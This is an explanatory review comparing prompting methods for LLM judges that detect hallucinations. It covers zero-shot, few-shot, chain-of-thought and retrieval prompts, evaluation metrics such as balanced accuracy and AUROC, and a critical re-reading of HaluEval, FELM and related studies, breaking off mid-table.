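# Prompting language models to detect hallucinations: zero-shot instructions, examples, step-by-step reasoning and retrieved evidence compared

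## What the judge is asked to do, and how its answers are scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluently even when they lack the facts. Researchers use the term hallucination for content that is false or that goes beyond the document a user asked the model to summarise. Hallucinations are hard to spot because a made-up highway number looks just like a real one. A busy system produces too much text for people to check it all by hand, so engineers often use another language model, or the same model in a separate call, to do the checking. This model, called a judge, reads a finished text and decides whether it contains a hallucination.

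The judge's prompt is the request sent to it. An engineer can write only an instruction (zero-shot), add labelled examples (few-shot), ask for reasoning before the verdict (chain-of-thought), or include evidence from a search engine or database (retrieval).

The same prompting techniques are also used for mitigation, which means making a model hallucinate less. In mitigation, the prompt goes to the model that writes the text, and success means fewer false claims. Detection begins once the text exists and is scored on how well it separates sound texts from bad ones. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) treats the two as separate topics. A search result that helps a model write the right answer may not help a judge reject a wrong one, and only an experiment on judges can show whether it does.

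The simplest prompts ask the judge for a Yes or No verdict, but many ask for more. The prompt in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) defines hallucination in one line as information that the article does not support, and asks the judge for a reason and the exact words that are unsupported. *ToolHACE* (2026), a test set for assistants that call outside software tools, requires the judge to give both the type of error and its location. A judge can reach the right verdict but identify the wrong words, so scores for verdicts are not comparable with scores for locating errors.

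A judge can assess a longer text as a whole or claim by claim. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026), a study at the job site Indeed, compared a single overall question with a prompt that makes the judge list the claims, check each one against the source and then combine the results. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy at checking attributions rose from 80.5% with the single question to 88.1% with the claim-by-claim prompt.

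### Wrong about the document, or wrong about the world

A faithfulness error is a claim that the source document does not support, while a factuality error is a claim that is false in the world. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes them by whether the source or world knowledge serves as the fact. Some researchers use "factuality" to mean agreement with the source, so it helps to check how a study labelled its texts before comparing its results with those of other studies.

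Huang and colleagues give examples of both. A passage places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and a model's summary moves it to the mountain ranges of central Africa. That is a faithfulness error, and a reader can find it without knowing any geography. A model that credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone makes a factuality error, and to catch it the reader has to know about Alexander Graham Bell or look him up. (Their own category of faithfulness is wider, and also takes in ignored instructions and faulty arithmetic.)

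The two standards can lead to opposite verdicts on the same answer. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true but unfaithful to the document, so a judge should flag it when checking against the document and accept it when checking against real-world facts.

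Bang and colleagues would go further and drop factuality from the definition of hallucination. They compare a model's output with its input and its training data, so a model whose training ended in 2023 and that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games is out of date but has not hallucinated. This distinction is useful for developers, because outdated knowledge and invention need different fixes. It is much less useful for a judge, which usually cannot inspect another model's training data, and the user gets a wrong answer either way. The workable standards for detection are therefore the source document and real-world facts.

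What the judge needs depends on which of them applies. If there is a source document, the judge compares the text with it. Everything required for the verdict is in the prompt, and knowledge from memory can even get in the way, as the Olympics example suggests. Without a document, the judge has only what it remembers from training or what is retrieved for it. Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis collected 50 studies of this second situation in *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs*. Seventeen relied on a judge model, of which six brought in outside evidence and 11 used the model's own knowledge. The reviewers point out that a judge without the relevant knowledge accepts invented claims and rejects true ones. A judge that learned from much the same text as the model it checks may also share that model's mistakes.

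### One question, four prompts

A question from *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) shows what each kind of prompt changes. The question is which U.S. highway, also known as the Midland Trail, gives access to Zilpo Road, a nine-mile byway in Kentucky. The true answer is U.S. Highway 60, and the false answer is U.S. Highway 70. The wording of the prompts below is simplified.

A zero-shot prompt could run like this:

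> Decide whether the answer contains false or invented information. Reply Yes or No.
> Question: Which U.S. highway gives access to Zilpo Road and is also known as the Midland Trail?
> Answer: U.S. Highway 70.

The right verdict is Yes, but it would be No if the last line had "U.S. Highway 60" instead. The prompt is about 35 words long and the reply is a single word, so this is the cheapest and fastest way to ask. However, the judge has to recall facts about a minor road in Kentucky. If it can't, it can only guess, and a one-word reply won't show that it guessed.

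A few-shot prompt puts some solved cases between the instruction and the question:

> Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer: Sydney. Verdict: Yes.
> Question: Who wrote Middlemarch? Answer: George Eliot. Verdict: No.

The examples show the judge how to format its reply and, more importantly, what counts as a hallucination. Well-chosen examples can settle whether an answer that is true but too vague counts, which is tedious to explain in words. They contain no information about Kentucky. The two examples here add 20 words to every call. In summarisation, each example has to include a document as well as its summary, so ten examples with 500-word articles would add more than 5,000 words to every call, and somebody has to label them first. To test the effect of examples fairly, everything else should stay fixed, as in *ToolHACE*, where the zero-shot and few-shot prompts to GPT-4o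 share their instructions and output format. Few-shot prompting leaves the model itself unchanged, unlike fine-tuning, which trains it on labelled cases.

A chain-of-thought prompt changes the instruction:

> List what the question requires, check the answer against each requirement, and only then write Yes or No.

A judge with a good memory might now write that the highway has to meet two conditions, that U.S. 60 passes through Morehead near the start of Zilpo Road and follows the old Midland Trail, and that the answer names a different highway. Breaking the question up may help the judge recall something it would otherwise have missed. But the reasoning relies on the same memory as the one-word reply, so a judge that misremembers can write an equally orderly paragraph in favour of Highway 70.

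Asking for step-by-step reasoning mostly adds to the output. The reply grows from one word to several dozen, and the user waits longer because models generate one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured the delay for reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer. Telling these models to think step by step made them take 20% to 80% longer and brought very little benefit. The study covers prompting in general, not hallucination detection, so its finding about delay is more likely to apply to judges than its finding about usefulness. Meincke and colleagues also found that many recent models reason without being asked. A "zero-shot" prompt to one of these models therefore still produces reasoning and takes more computation than the one above.

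The evidence-supplied version adds a passage:

> Evidence: Zilpo Road begins south of Morehead, Kentucky, and drivers reach it from U.S. Highway 60. That highway follows the historic Midland Trail.

This is the only one of the four prompts that gives the judge information about the road. The judge can compare the answer with a retrieved passage instead of relying on memory, so it can reach the right verdict even if it has never encountered the name Zilpo. The passage is short, but finding it takes more work, because a system has to write a query, wait for the search and choose a passage from the results. Bestetti and colleagues list running time and engineering complexity among the drawbacks. They also note that recent and obscure facts remain hard to verify from public sources. If the passage is off topic or doesn't mention the highway, the judge has to decide whether missing support counts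 as a hallucination, so the instruction should specify how to treat these cases.

In practice, people combine these methods, so a label such as "zero-shot" doesn't fully describe a prompt. The prompt in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* is zero-shot because it contains no labelled examples, but it also supplies the source article and asks for a detailed reason before the offending words. The judge therefore writes out some reasoning, even though the researchers had turned the models' built-in thinking off or down to its minimum.

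### Counting the errors

Researchers score a judge by comparing its verdicts with labels, usually from people. Flagging "Highway 70" is a true positive (TP), and letting it pass is a false negative (FN). Flagging "Highway 60" is a false positive (FP), and letting it pass is a true negative (TN). The usual measures are ratios based on the counts of these four outcomes.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
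|---|---|---|
| Recall, R | TP / (TP + FN) | What share of the hallucinated texts does the judge flag? |
| False positive rate, F | FP / (FP + TN) | What share of the sound texts does it wrongly flag? |
| Precision, P | TP / (TP + FP) | What share of the flagged texts really are hallucinated? |
| F1 | 2PR / (P + R) | How good are precision and recall together? |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all texts | What share of all verdicts is right? |
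| Balanced accuracy | (R + 1 − F) / 2 | What is the average accuracy on the two groups of texts? |

In *Hallucination to Truth*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) reviewed 64 studies of fact-checking with language models and found that accuracy, precision, recall and F1 were widely used. They add that these measures can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. In an extreme case from *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental-health chatbots, a detector called SAC3 reached an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.90 by classifying every response as sound. Its recall was zero, and its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

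F1 can instead overrate a judge that flags too many texts, because its formula leaves out true negatives, the sound texts that the judge correctly leaves unflagged. On a test set where half the texts are hallucinated, a judge that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Its balanced accuracy is again 50%. Some studies instead report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for hallucinated texts and the F1 for sound ones. Macro-F1 accounts for true negatives, but it still varies with the proportion of hallucinated texts in the test set.

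The mix matters because it enters into precision. Let p be the share of hallucinated texts among all N texts. The judge flags pRN of the hallucinated ones and (1 − p)FN of the sound ones (F times N here, not the false negatives of the table), and precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two. N cancels out:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Precision changes when only the proportions of the groups of texts change, but recall and the false positive rate don't, because each is measured within one group. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows the size of this effect with a worked example comparing two judges on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule. The arithmetic is the same for hallucinations. The last two rows of the table apply the formula above to shares other than 8.3%.

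| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 76% | 57% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |
| Precision at 8.3% bad texts | 32% | 41% |
| Precision at 50% bad texts | 84% | 88% |
| Precision at 1% bad texts | 5% | 7% |

A judge that scores very well on a test set where half the texts are bad can therefore be wrong in 19 out of 20 alarms when only one text in a hundred is bad. Researchers build many test sets to be close to half and half, so precision or F1 on such a set is not a reliable forecast for a live system.

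Judge B scores higher on accuracy and F1, but Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy for estimating how often different models misbehave, in order to rank the models. If the true share of bad texts is x, a judge will measure it as Rx + F(1 − x). The measured difference between two models is then the true difference multiplied by R − F, and balanced accuracy is that factor rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In 100,000 simulated contests, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best one for ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% when the judge was chosen by accuracy and 61.7% when it was chosen by F1.

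The argument is sound for ranking models but weaker for someone who acts on every flag. On those 1,000 responses, Judge A caught 16 more violations than Judge B and raised 64 more false alarms, four for each extra catch. That is worthwhile if a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in ten seconds and a miss could harm a patient, but it may well not be if every false alarm blocks a correct answer from reaching a customer. Balanced accuracy gives a point of recall the same weight as a point of false positive rate, and users have to judge whether that weighting suits their purpose.

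All of these measures also assume that the labels are correct, but sometimes they are wrong. When Qi and colleagues gave their judge stricter checks for the accuracy of job details, its measured accuracy fell from 95.6% to 82.1%. A review of cases where the judge and the existing labels disagreed confirmed that 67 samples had outdated labels.

### From a verdict to a score

A judge that answers only Yes or No has one recall and one false positive rate. Suppose a new prompt raises Judge B's recall from 57% to 76% and its false positive rate from 8% to 15%, matching Judge A. The judge may have become better at telling texts with hallucinations from those without, or it may only have become more likely to flag any text. Whenever a prompt raises both rates, the rates alone cannot fully separate these explanations.

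If the judge gives each text a score between 0 and 1, the user can set a threshold and flag every text that scores above it. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Researchers can then compare two prompts at the same false positive rate, for instance by reporting each prompt's recall when that rate is capped at 1%. They can also summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated text scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

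One source for the score is token probability. Before a model writes each token it assigns a probability to every possible next one. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, stop the judge at the point where its verdict belongs and read off the probabilities of the two permitted labels, PASS and FAIL:

score = P(FAIL) / (P(FAIL) + P(PASS))

If the judge evaluating the answer "Highway 70" gives FAIL a probability of 0.88 and PASS 0.10, the score is about 0.9. This is above the default threshold of 0.5, so the answer is flagged. If a user raised the threshold to 0.95 to reduce false alarms, the answer would not be flagged.

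This method needs token probabilities, which vendors often withhold. Qi and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, Anthropic offered none for any Claude model, and OpenAI hid them whenever its models were reasoning. Even when available, the probabilities may not be useful. When Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini return its analysis and verdict in JSON, at least 99.4% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999. They varied too little for a threshold to separate cases, and the AUROC on three public test sets was between 0.37 and 0.52. On some of Indeed's own data, however, the same signal reached an AUROC of 0.91 for one hallucination check, so the method is worth testing on the data at hand before anyone relies on it.

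The score can also come from stated confidence, where the prompt asks the judge how sure it is. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tests several wordings, with scales from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100, and a version that also invites the judge to voice its doubts while thinking. The number is the judge's confidence in its verdict, so it has to be converted into a hallucination score. A "Yes" at 80% becomes 0.8, and a "No" at 80% becomes 0.2. This method works with any model that can follow the instruction.

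Stated confidence scores tend to cluster on the same values. If 6% of the sound texts score exactly 95, a threshold that keeps false alarms to 1% must be above 95, so it misses every faulty text scored 95 or lower. Chegini and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities on nine safety datasets, using the model QwQ-32B and holding false alarms to 1%. With reasoning off, the model detected an average of 30.6% of the unsafe texts using token probabilities and 10.0% using stated confidence. Recall with stated confidence was zero on five of the datasets. With reasoning on, the averages were 16.8% and 15.5%. These figures are only a rough guide to hallucination detection because they come from safety texts, but stated confidence scores should cluster there too.

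The remaining option is to ask the question several times, with some randomness in the model's output, and use the share of Yes votes as the score. This needs no special access, but Qi and colleagues put the cost at three to five times that of a single call. Five votes also allow only six different scores, which is again coarse for a strict limit on false alarms.

Researchers disagree about which signal is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons, some of which favored stated confidence, some token probability on less common questions, and some agreement among samples. It also presents evidence that the best signal can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers are identical. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reasonably concludes that the signals are not interchangeable and that a study should state which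 one it tested.

The best detector also depends on how many false alarms the user can tolerate. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY compared 13 detectors at false positive rates from 1% to 15% in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026). On a set of ambiguous questions, one method did best when the limit was 1% to 3%, and another did best when the limit was looser. These detectors measure a model's uncertainty about its own answers instead of prompting a judge, but the lesson about thresholds applies to both. Pawar and colleagues stress that false alarms take up human reviewers' time, and that even methods that need no training labels need a threshold set on representative data. Collot and colleagues add that the labelled texts used to set the threshold must be separate from those used for the final test.

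A strict limit on the false positive rate can be worth a large loss of recall because it can raise precision. If 5% of texts are hallucinated, a judge with 60% recall and a 10% false positive rate has a precision of 24%, so about three in four of its alarms are false. If a higher threshold cuts the false positive rate to 1% and recall to 30%, precision rises to 61%.

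## The first side-by-side comparison: HaluEval in 2023

Researchers began testing whether ChatGPT could check text as well as write it within a few months of its release. HaluEval, which Li and colleagues released in May 2023, covered four kinds of text: answers to factual questions, turns in a dialogue, news summaries, and replies to everyday requests. Li and colleagues also ran several prompts on the same texts, so readers can compare a baseline prompt with ones that add a supporting passage or a request for reasoning. Later researchers have reused both the texts and the prompts, so it matters which of the original results are reliable.

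### Building the test set

Li and colleagues got 30,000 of their 35,000 texts by telling ChatGPT to make things up. They drew 10,000 items at random from each of three public datasets: HotpotQA for questions, OpenDialKG for dialogue and CNN/Daily Mail for summaries. For each item, they gave ChatGPT the correct text from the dataset, the passage or article it was based on, a description of the kind of mistake to make, and some worked examples. The Zilpo Road question from the previous section is one of the worked examples.

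The kinds of mistake differed by task. For questions, ChatGPT could contradict the facts, misread the question, answer too broadly or too narrowly, or draw a conclusion that the passage doesn't support. In dialogue, it could replace a name with a similar one, a dissimilar one or one of another type, for example by naming Steven Spielberg instead of Christopher Nolan as the director of *The Dark Knight*. In summaries, it could add something true that the article doesn't mention, add something false, or contradict the article.

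ChatGPT wrote two false versions of each text, one from an instruction given all at once and one from the same instruction given piece by piece in a conversation. It then received both versions in a new prompt, with an instruction to pick the correct one. The version it picked went into the test set, on the reasoning that a plausible falsehood is harder to catch.

This filter has an awkward consequence. ChatGPT was also the main judge in the experiments, so it faced false answers that it had already preferred once. Its low scores may partly reflect that, and a model with different blind spots might find the same answers easier. (The older GPT-3 did worse still, and stayed within 1.3 points of the 50% that guessing would earn on all three tasks.)

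The labels are also less certain than they look, because anything ChatGPT wrote when told to hallucinate counts as a hallucination, whether or not a reader would call it one. One worked example uses an article about a panther chameleon that a dog walker found at Marl Park. The "hallucinated" summary says that a chameleon found in a Cardiff park has been put down after its owners abandoned and neglected it. The article supports nearly all of this, although the text in the prompt never mentions Cardiff. But the summary labeled correct has the same fault, because it places the animal in Cardiff Bay. A strict judge would flag both summaries and be marked wrong on one of them.

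People labelled the remaining 5,000 texts. Li and colleagues took 52,000 user requests from the Alpaca dataset, had ChatGPT answer each one three times, and kept the 5,000 requests whose answers differed most. A model that is inventing things tends to invent something different each time, so this step concentrates the errors. Three labellers then checked each response for unverifiable, false or irrelevant content, and the majority decided. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, they flagged a response that named "Cat with Blue Ribbon", supposedly taken by Antoine Claudet in 1840, as the oldest photo of a cat. Such mistakes arose naturally, so this part of HaluEval is closer to real use than the 30,000 deliberately written falsehoods.

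### What each prompt did to ChatGPT's accuracy

The table gives ChatGPT's accuracy in percent, with the change from the baseline in brackets. In the last row, ChatGPT also received the correct version of the text for comparison.

| Prompt | Question answering | Dialogue | Summarisation | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.59 | 72.40 | 58.53 | 86.22 |
| With knowledge | 76.83 (+14.24) | 73.80 (+1.40) | not run | 90.73 (+4.51) |
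| With reasoning | 59.58 (−3.01) | 71.39 (−1.01) | 61.21 (+2.68) | 86.50 (+0.28) |
| With correct version | 49.19 (−13.40) | 68.67 (−3.73) | 49.46 (−9.07) | not run |

Some of these changes are too small to mean much. If two runs of 10,000 verdicts are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference between them is 0.6 to 0.7 points. The loss from reasoning in question answering and the gain in summarisation are much larger than that. The loss in dialogue could be chance, as could the gain on general requests, which amounts to 14 verdicts out of 5,000.

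Li and colleagues write in the abstract that adding reasoning steps helps models recognize hallucinations, and they kept that sentence when they published the paper at a conference that December. Their scores don't support it as a general claim, since reasoning lowered two of the four scores and clearly raised only one. They are more accurate in the body of the paper, where they describe the losses in question answering and dialogue.

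The HaluEval paper explains the losses from step-by-step reasoning by saying that reasoning adds no facts and may interfere with the verdict. This fits the pattern across tasks, since the model had a source text to reason about only when it judged summaries.

They also suggest that reasoning helps with summaries by exposing contradictions with the article, but this more specific explanation is weaker. They classified only 57 of the 3,868 false summaries that ChatGPT missed at baseline as contradicting the article. Catching all 57 would account for at most 0.57 points of the 2.68-point gain.

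The small benefit of knowledge in dialogue also needs a better explanation than the one in the paper. Li and colleagues suppose that outside knowledge cannot easily expose a swapped name, but a passage that names Nolan as the director of *The Dark Knight* gives a model what it needs to reject Spielberg. The reason may instead be that most of ChatGPT's mistakes were false alarms. Its accuracy of 72.40% on 10,000 replies means 2,760 mistakes, and only 891 of those were false replies it missed. The rest, about two-thirds, were correct replies it labeled as false, and a passage may do little to prevent that kind of mistake.

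Supplying the correct version lowered accuracy the most. Li and colleagues think the true and false versions were so similar that they confused ChatGPT. Similarity does not seem to fully explain the drop, because accuracy fell least on dialogue, where most false replies differ from the true one by a similar name. The test also has little bearing on few-shot prompting, because ChatGPT saw two versions of the same text and presumably was not told which was correct.

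### The errors that ChatGPT missed

Li and colleagues also sorted the misses by the kind of mistake that ChatGPT had been told to make. They report that in every task, over half of the misses belong to the first kind on that task's list, and they describe these texts as factually correct but in conflict with the context. These shares are correct, but they mean little unless we also know what share of all the false texts belongs to each kind.

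| Task | First kind, share of all false texts | First kind, share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 23% | 50% |
| Dialogue | 83% | 52% |
| Summarisation | 26% | 80% |

In question answering, the first kind really was hard for ChatGPT. Conclusions that the passage doesn't support were even harder, making up 12% of the false answers but 33% of those ChatGPT missed. The finding reverses in dialogue, where swaps of similar names were the easiest kind to catch. They made up 83% of the false replies but only 52% of the misses.

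The summarisation figures can't be right as they stand, because they include 3,106 misses of the first kind and the test set contains only 2,614 such summaries. Either the two counts use different categories or one of them is wrong, so the figure of 57 missed contradictions is also less reliable.

The description doesn't fit all three tasks either. A summary can be true and still go beyond its article, but a reply that credits Spielberg with Nolan's film is false. For questions, the paper's text lists misreading the question first, while the prompt that produced the answers lists factual contradiction first, with Highway 70 as its example. At most, then, the summarisation results support the idea that judges mainly overlook true statements that don't fit the context, and the counts for that task are faulty.

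### Problems with the comparison

HaluEval's baseline is a few-shot prompt, not a zero-shot one. The prompts for questions, dialogue and summaries all describe the possible kinds of mistake and give examples with their verdicts. The prompt for questions, for instance, shows the answer "U.S. Highway 60" with the verdict No before presenting the question to be judged. The experiment therefore measures what knowledge and reasoning add to a few-shot prompt, but it can't show whether the examples help.

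The knowledge is also better than a search would normally provide. Li and colleagues describe it as facts retrieved from Wikipedia, but the dataset pairs each question with a passage that contains the answer, and ChatGPT had that passage when it wrote the false answer. The 14-point gain is best read as an estimate of how much perfect retrieval helps.

In *KnowHalu*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of passages matters. They ran HaluEval's question-answering prompts on Starling-7B, a small open model, once with HaluEval's original passages, which they call "ground truth knowledge", and once with passages that their own system retrieved from Wikipedia. They also reported accuracy separately for false and correct answers, which gives the recall and false positive rate that HaluEval does not report.

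| Prompt | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.2% | 19.7% | 56.75% |
| With reasoning | 68.7% | 74.0% | 47.35% |
| With HaluEval's passage | 82.0% | 60.0% | 61.00% |
| With retrieved passages | 33.0% | 39.7% | 46.65% |

Starling-7B did worse with retrieved passages than with no passage. Even the original passages raised its score by only four points, because the model caught far more false answers but also rejected 60% of the correct ones. Reasoning similarly helped it catch false answers but made it reject even more correct ones. Starling-7B is only one small model, and ChatGPT may have behaved differently. But HaluEval's single accuracy figure would hide such a shift, which later tests of reasoning were able to look for.

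In the first version of the paper, labellers had flagged 616 of the 5,000 responses to general requests, and ChatGPT's main result on them was 86.22%. In the final version, the number of flagged responses is 977 and the main result is 79.44%, but the column for general requests in the comparison of prompts still starts from 86.22%. The most likely explanation is that Li and colleagues revised the labels and recalculated only one of the two tables.

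Neither score is good. A judge that answered No to everything would score higher than ChatGPT on both sets of labels, with 87.68% on the first and 80.46% on the final set. The reasoning prompt's 86.50% is also below 87.68%.

The 90.73% accuracy with knowledge is also hard to interpret. Accuracy on 5,000 texts would be a multiple of 0.02%, so this figure must come from a different set of texts. The first version mentions a trial on 100 requests, but that would give a whole-number percentage. If the final labels apply, the proper baseline is 79.44% and the gain is about 11 points instead of 4.5. Knowledge probably helps with general requests, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

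A last weakness is that length may give away the false answers. The instructions for questions and summaries allowed the false text to be about five words longer than the correct text. This hardly matters in a summary, but the correct answer to a question may be a single word. One question, for example, is about the party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972, and the answer is "Conservative". Software trained on HaluEval could learn to flag longer answers without checking any facts. A prompted judge is given only a handful of solved cases, so it has less opportunity to learn this pattern. ChatGPT's score of 62.59% suggests that it made little use of length, if length is a clue at all.

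### Other comparisons from the same year

Three other studies from 2023 tested some of the same choices on different texts. The earliest, *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (Luo, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023), came out in March, two months before HaluEval. The researchers gave ChatGPT articles and summaries from six existing datasets and asked whether each summary was consistent with its article. One prompt asked for a yes or no. The other was identical except that it asked ChatGPT to explain its reasoning step by step first. Neither prompt contained examples, so both were zero-shot.

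Reasoning raised balanced accuracy on five of the six datasets, by between 1.7 and 11.0 points, and lowered it by 1.6 on the sixth. The average gain was 4.5 points. This agrees with HaluEval's result for summaries. It is also better evidence, because the six datasets include errors that summarisation systems made on their own, and balanced accuracy isn't distorted by an uneven mix of labels. Luo and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to accept a summary whose wording resembled the article's, whether or not the meaning matched, which would help explain why it missed so many of HaluEval's false summaries. They also tried few-shot prompts but dropped them because the results changed with the number, order and labels of the examples.

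Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of examples in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*. They used 150 pairs of a news article and a summary sentence from the FactCC dataset. Software had introduced an error into 125 of the summary sentences by changing a date, name, number or pronoun, or by negating the sentence. They ran 17 models with several types of prompt and averaged the results within each type. One type asked for the verdict first and then the evidence for it, meaning the model's own justification rather than anything found by a search. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for the six models with the best zero-shot scores.

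| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Reasoning first | Verdict, then evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 85.7 | 78.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 84.3 | 82.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Davinci-003 | 82.3 | 78.4 | 85.5 | 76.8 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 82.3 | 75.5 | 73.1 | 71.3 |
| Bard | 79.3 | 72.3 | 82.0 | 71.9 |
| Claude 1.3 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 79.7 | 77.2 |

GPT-4 did best with the plain instruction, and each addition made it worse. Of these six models, only Claude improved with examples. Reasoning helped three of them, made almost no difference to GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, and lowered the scores of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 by between 5 and 10 points. The gain from reasoning that HaluEval found for ChatGPT on summaries, as did Luo and colleagues, therefore doesn't hold for every model, or even for every set of summaries.

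This study's written conclusions don't match its table. Laban and colleagues write that examples improved eight of 12 models, by an average of 2.7 points. In the table, examples lowered the scores of 10 of the 17 models, and the average change was a loss of 1.3 points. They also write that giving the verdict before the evidence usually worked better than reasoning first, but in the table it scored lower for 10 of the 12 models tested both ways. The text may describe an earlier run.

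Small differences between prompts in the table mean little, because only 25 of the 150 sentences were sound, so one extra false alarm in a single run lowers balanced accuracy by two points. Models could also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. When an annotator read the explanations for sentences that the models had flagged, only GPT-4, Claude and Bard had identified the actual error more than half of the time.

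The closest counterpart to HaluEval, *FELM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), appeared in October. It collected 847 ChatGPT responses on world knowledge, science, mathematics, reasoning, and writing and recommendations, and divided them into 4,425 segments. The researchers had not told ChatGPT to make mistakes. Crowd workers' annotations were too poor to use, so six experts did the work instead, marking 785 segments as wrong and saving links to the pages they had relied on. The model acting as judge then had to list the wrong segments.

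Each judge used four prompts. The first was plain, the second asked for reasoning, the third added the addresses of the experts' links, and the fourth added the most relevant text from the linked pages. All four contained one worked example, so again none was strictly zero-shot. The scores below are F1 for faulty segments, in percent.

| Judge | Plain | With reasoning | With link addresses | With linked text |
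|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 28.9 | 25.8 | 27.7 | 29.4 |
| ChatGPT | 4.9 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4 | 35.4 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 48.3 |

Vicuna, an open model, had a much higher F1 score than ChatGPT because it flagged too much, which F1 rewards. Its balanced accuracy with the plain prompt was 50.6%, about the same as guessing. ChatGPT flagged too little and caught only 2.9% of the errors. Chen and colleagues suspect that a model has particular trouble spotting its own mistakes, which could also have held ChatGPT back on HaluEval.

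The two studies agree that evidence helps. ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored best when given the linked text, and GPT-4's recall rose from 24.4% to 39.2% with almost no loss of precision. *FActScore* (2023), another early test of judges on long texts, supports this finding, as its best ChatGPT-based judge without retrieval did worse than every judge with retrieval.

FELM shares HaluEval's main limitation, because the judge didn't have to find the evidence. The linked pages were the ones the experts had used to decide the labels. The addresses alone produced about three-quarters of GPT-4's gain, even though the prompt contained no text from the pages. The titles in the addresses may have been enough for GPT-4 to recall facts from its training.

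When prompted to reason step by step, ChatGPT did slightly worse, as it had on HaluEval's questions and dialogue, while GPT-4 gained 6.6 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4's stronger reasoning ability. They may be right, but GPT-4 lost 5.6 points with step-by-step reasoning on the summary sentences of Laban and colleagues, so a model's ability alone doesn't determine whether such prompting helps.

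FELM also restricted reasoning unusually tightly. The prompt asked for reasons only about segments with errors, and replies were limited to 100 tokens, so a judge had little room to work through a long response before its verdict. Chen and colleagues also reversed ChatGPT's loss by sampling several reasoned replies to each prompt and combining their answers, which raised its score well above that of the plain prompt.

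## Instructions alone: zero-shot judges against human labels

HaluEval's baseline was few-shot, so it didn't measure how well models detect hallucinations from instructions alone. Later studies tested newer models without examples, and the results vary widely. Two models from 2025 agreed with human labels on 86% to 89% of news summaries. Six open models missed between 28% and 72% of the hallucinations in real chatbot conversations, and GPT-4o-mini missed more than 90% of the hallucinations in mental-health advice. Some of these apparent mistakes are mistakes in the labels, and the study of news summaries tried to find out how many.

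### Letting the models judge first

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* used a prompt that told GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to give a reason and then quote the shortest exact string of unsupported words or write "none", rather than answer Yes or No. The researchers counted anything other than "none" as a flag, so the models could only flag a summary by pointing to something in it.

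The summaries came from two existing datasets of news articles. QAGS-C has 235 summaries, and three annotators judged each sentence. A summary counted as hallucinated if the majority rejected any of its sentences, which gave a hallucination rate of 51.9%. SummEval has 1,600 summaries, and a summary counted as free of hallucination only if all three experts gave it full marks for consistency, which gave a rate of 18.4%.

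GPT-5 Mini's accuracy was 86.0% on QAGS-C and 88.7% on SummEval, and Gemini's was 87.7% and 86.9%. A judge that never flagged anything would score 81.6% on SummEval, so the models' scores there are less impressive than they look. The two models agreed with each other on over 91% of the summaries in each dataset, more often than either agreed with the labels.

Two of the researchers then reviewed the cases where the models and the label did not all agree. They covered all 41 such cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. The table shows how often they sided with the model or models that disagreed with the label.

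| Disagreement with the label | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Both models flagged a "sound" summary | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| One model flagged a "sound" summary | 7 of 7 | 22 of 27 |
| Both models passed a "hallucinated" summary | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |
| One model passed a "hallucinated" summary | 0 of 13 | 1 of 10 |

In total, the reviewers overturned 22 of the 41 labels and 78 of the 100. They accepted nearly every flag but were much less willing to clear summaries the original annotators had marked as bad. The recall and false positive rates, calculated from the paper's counts, show the effect on QAGS-C most clearly.

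| QAGS-C | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
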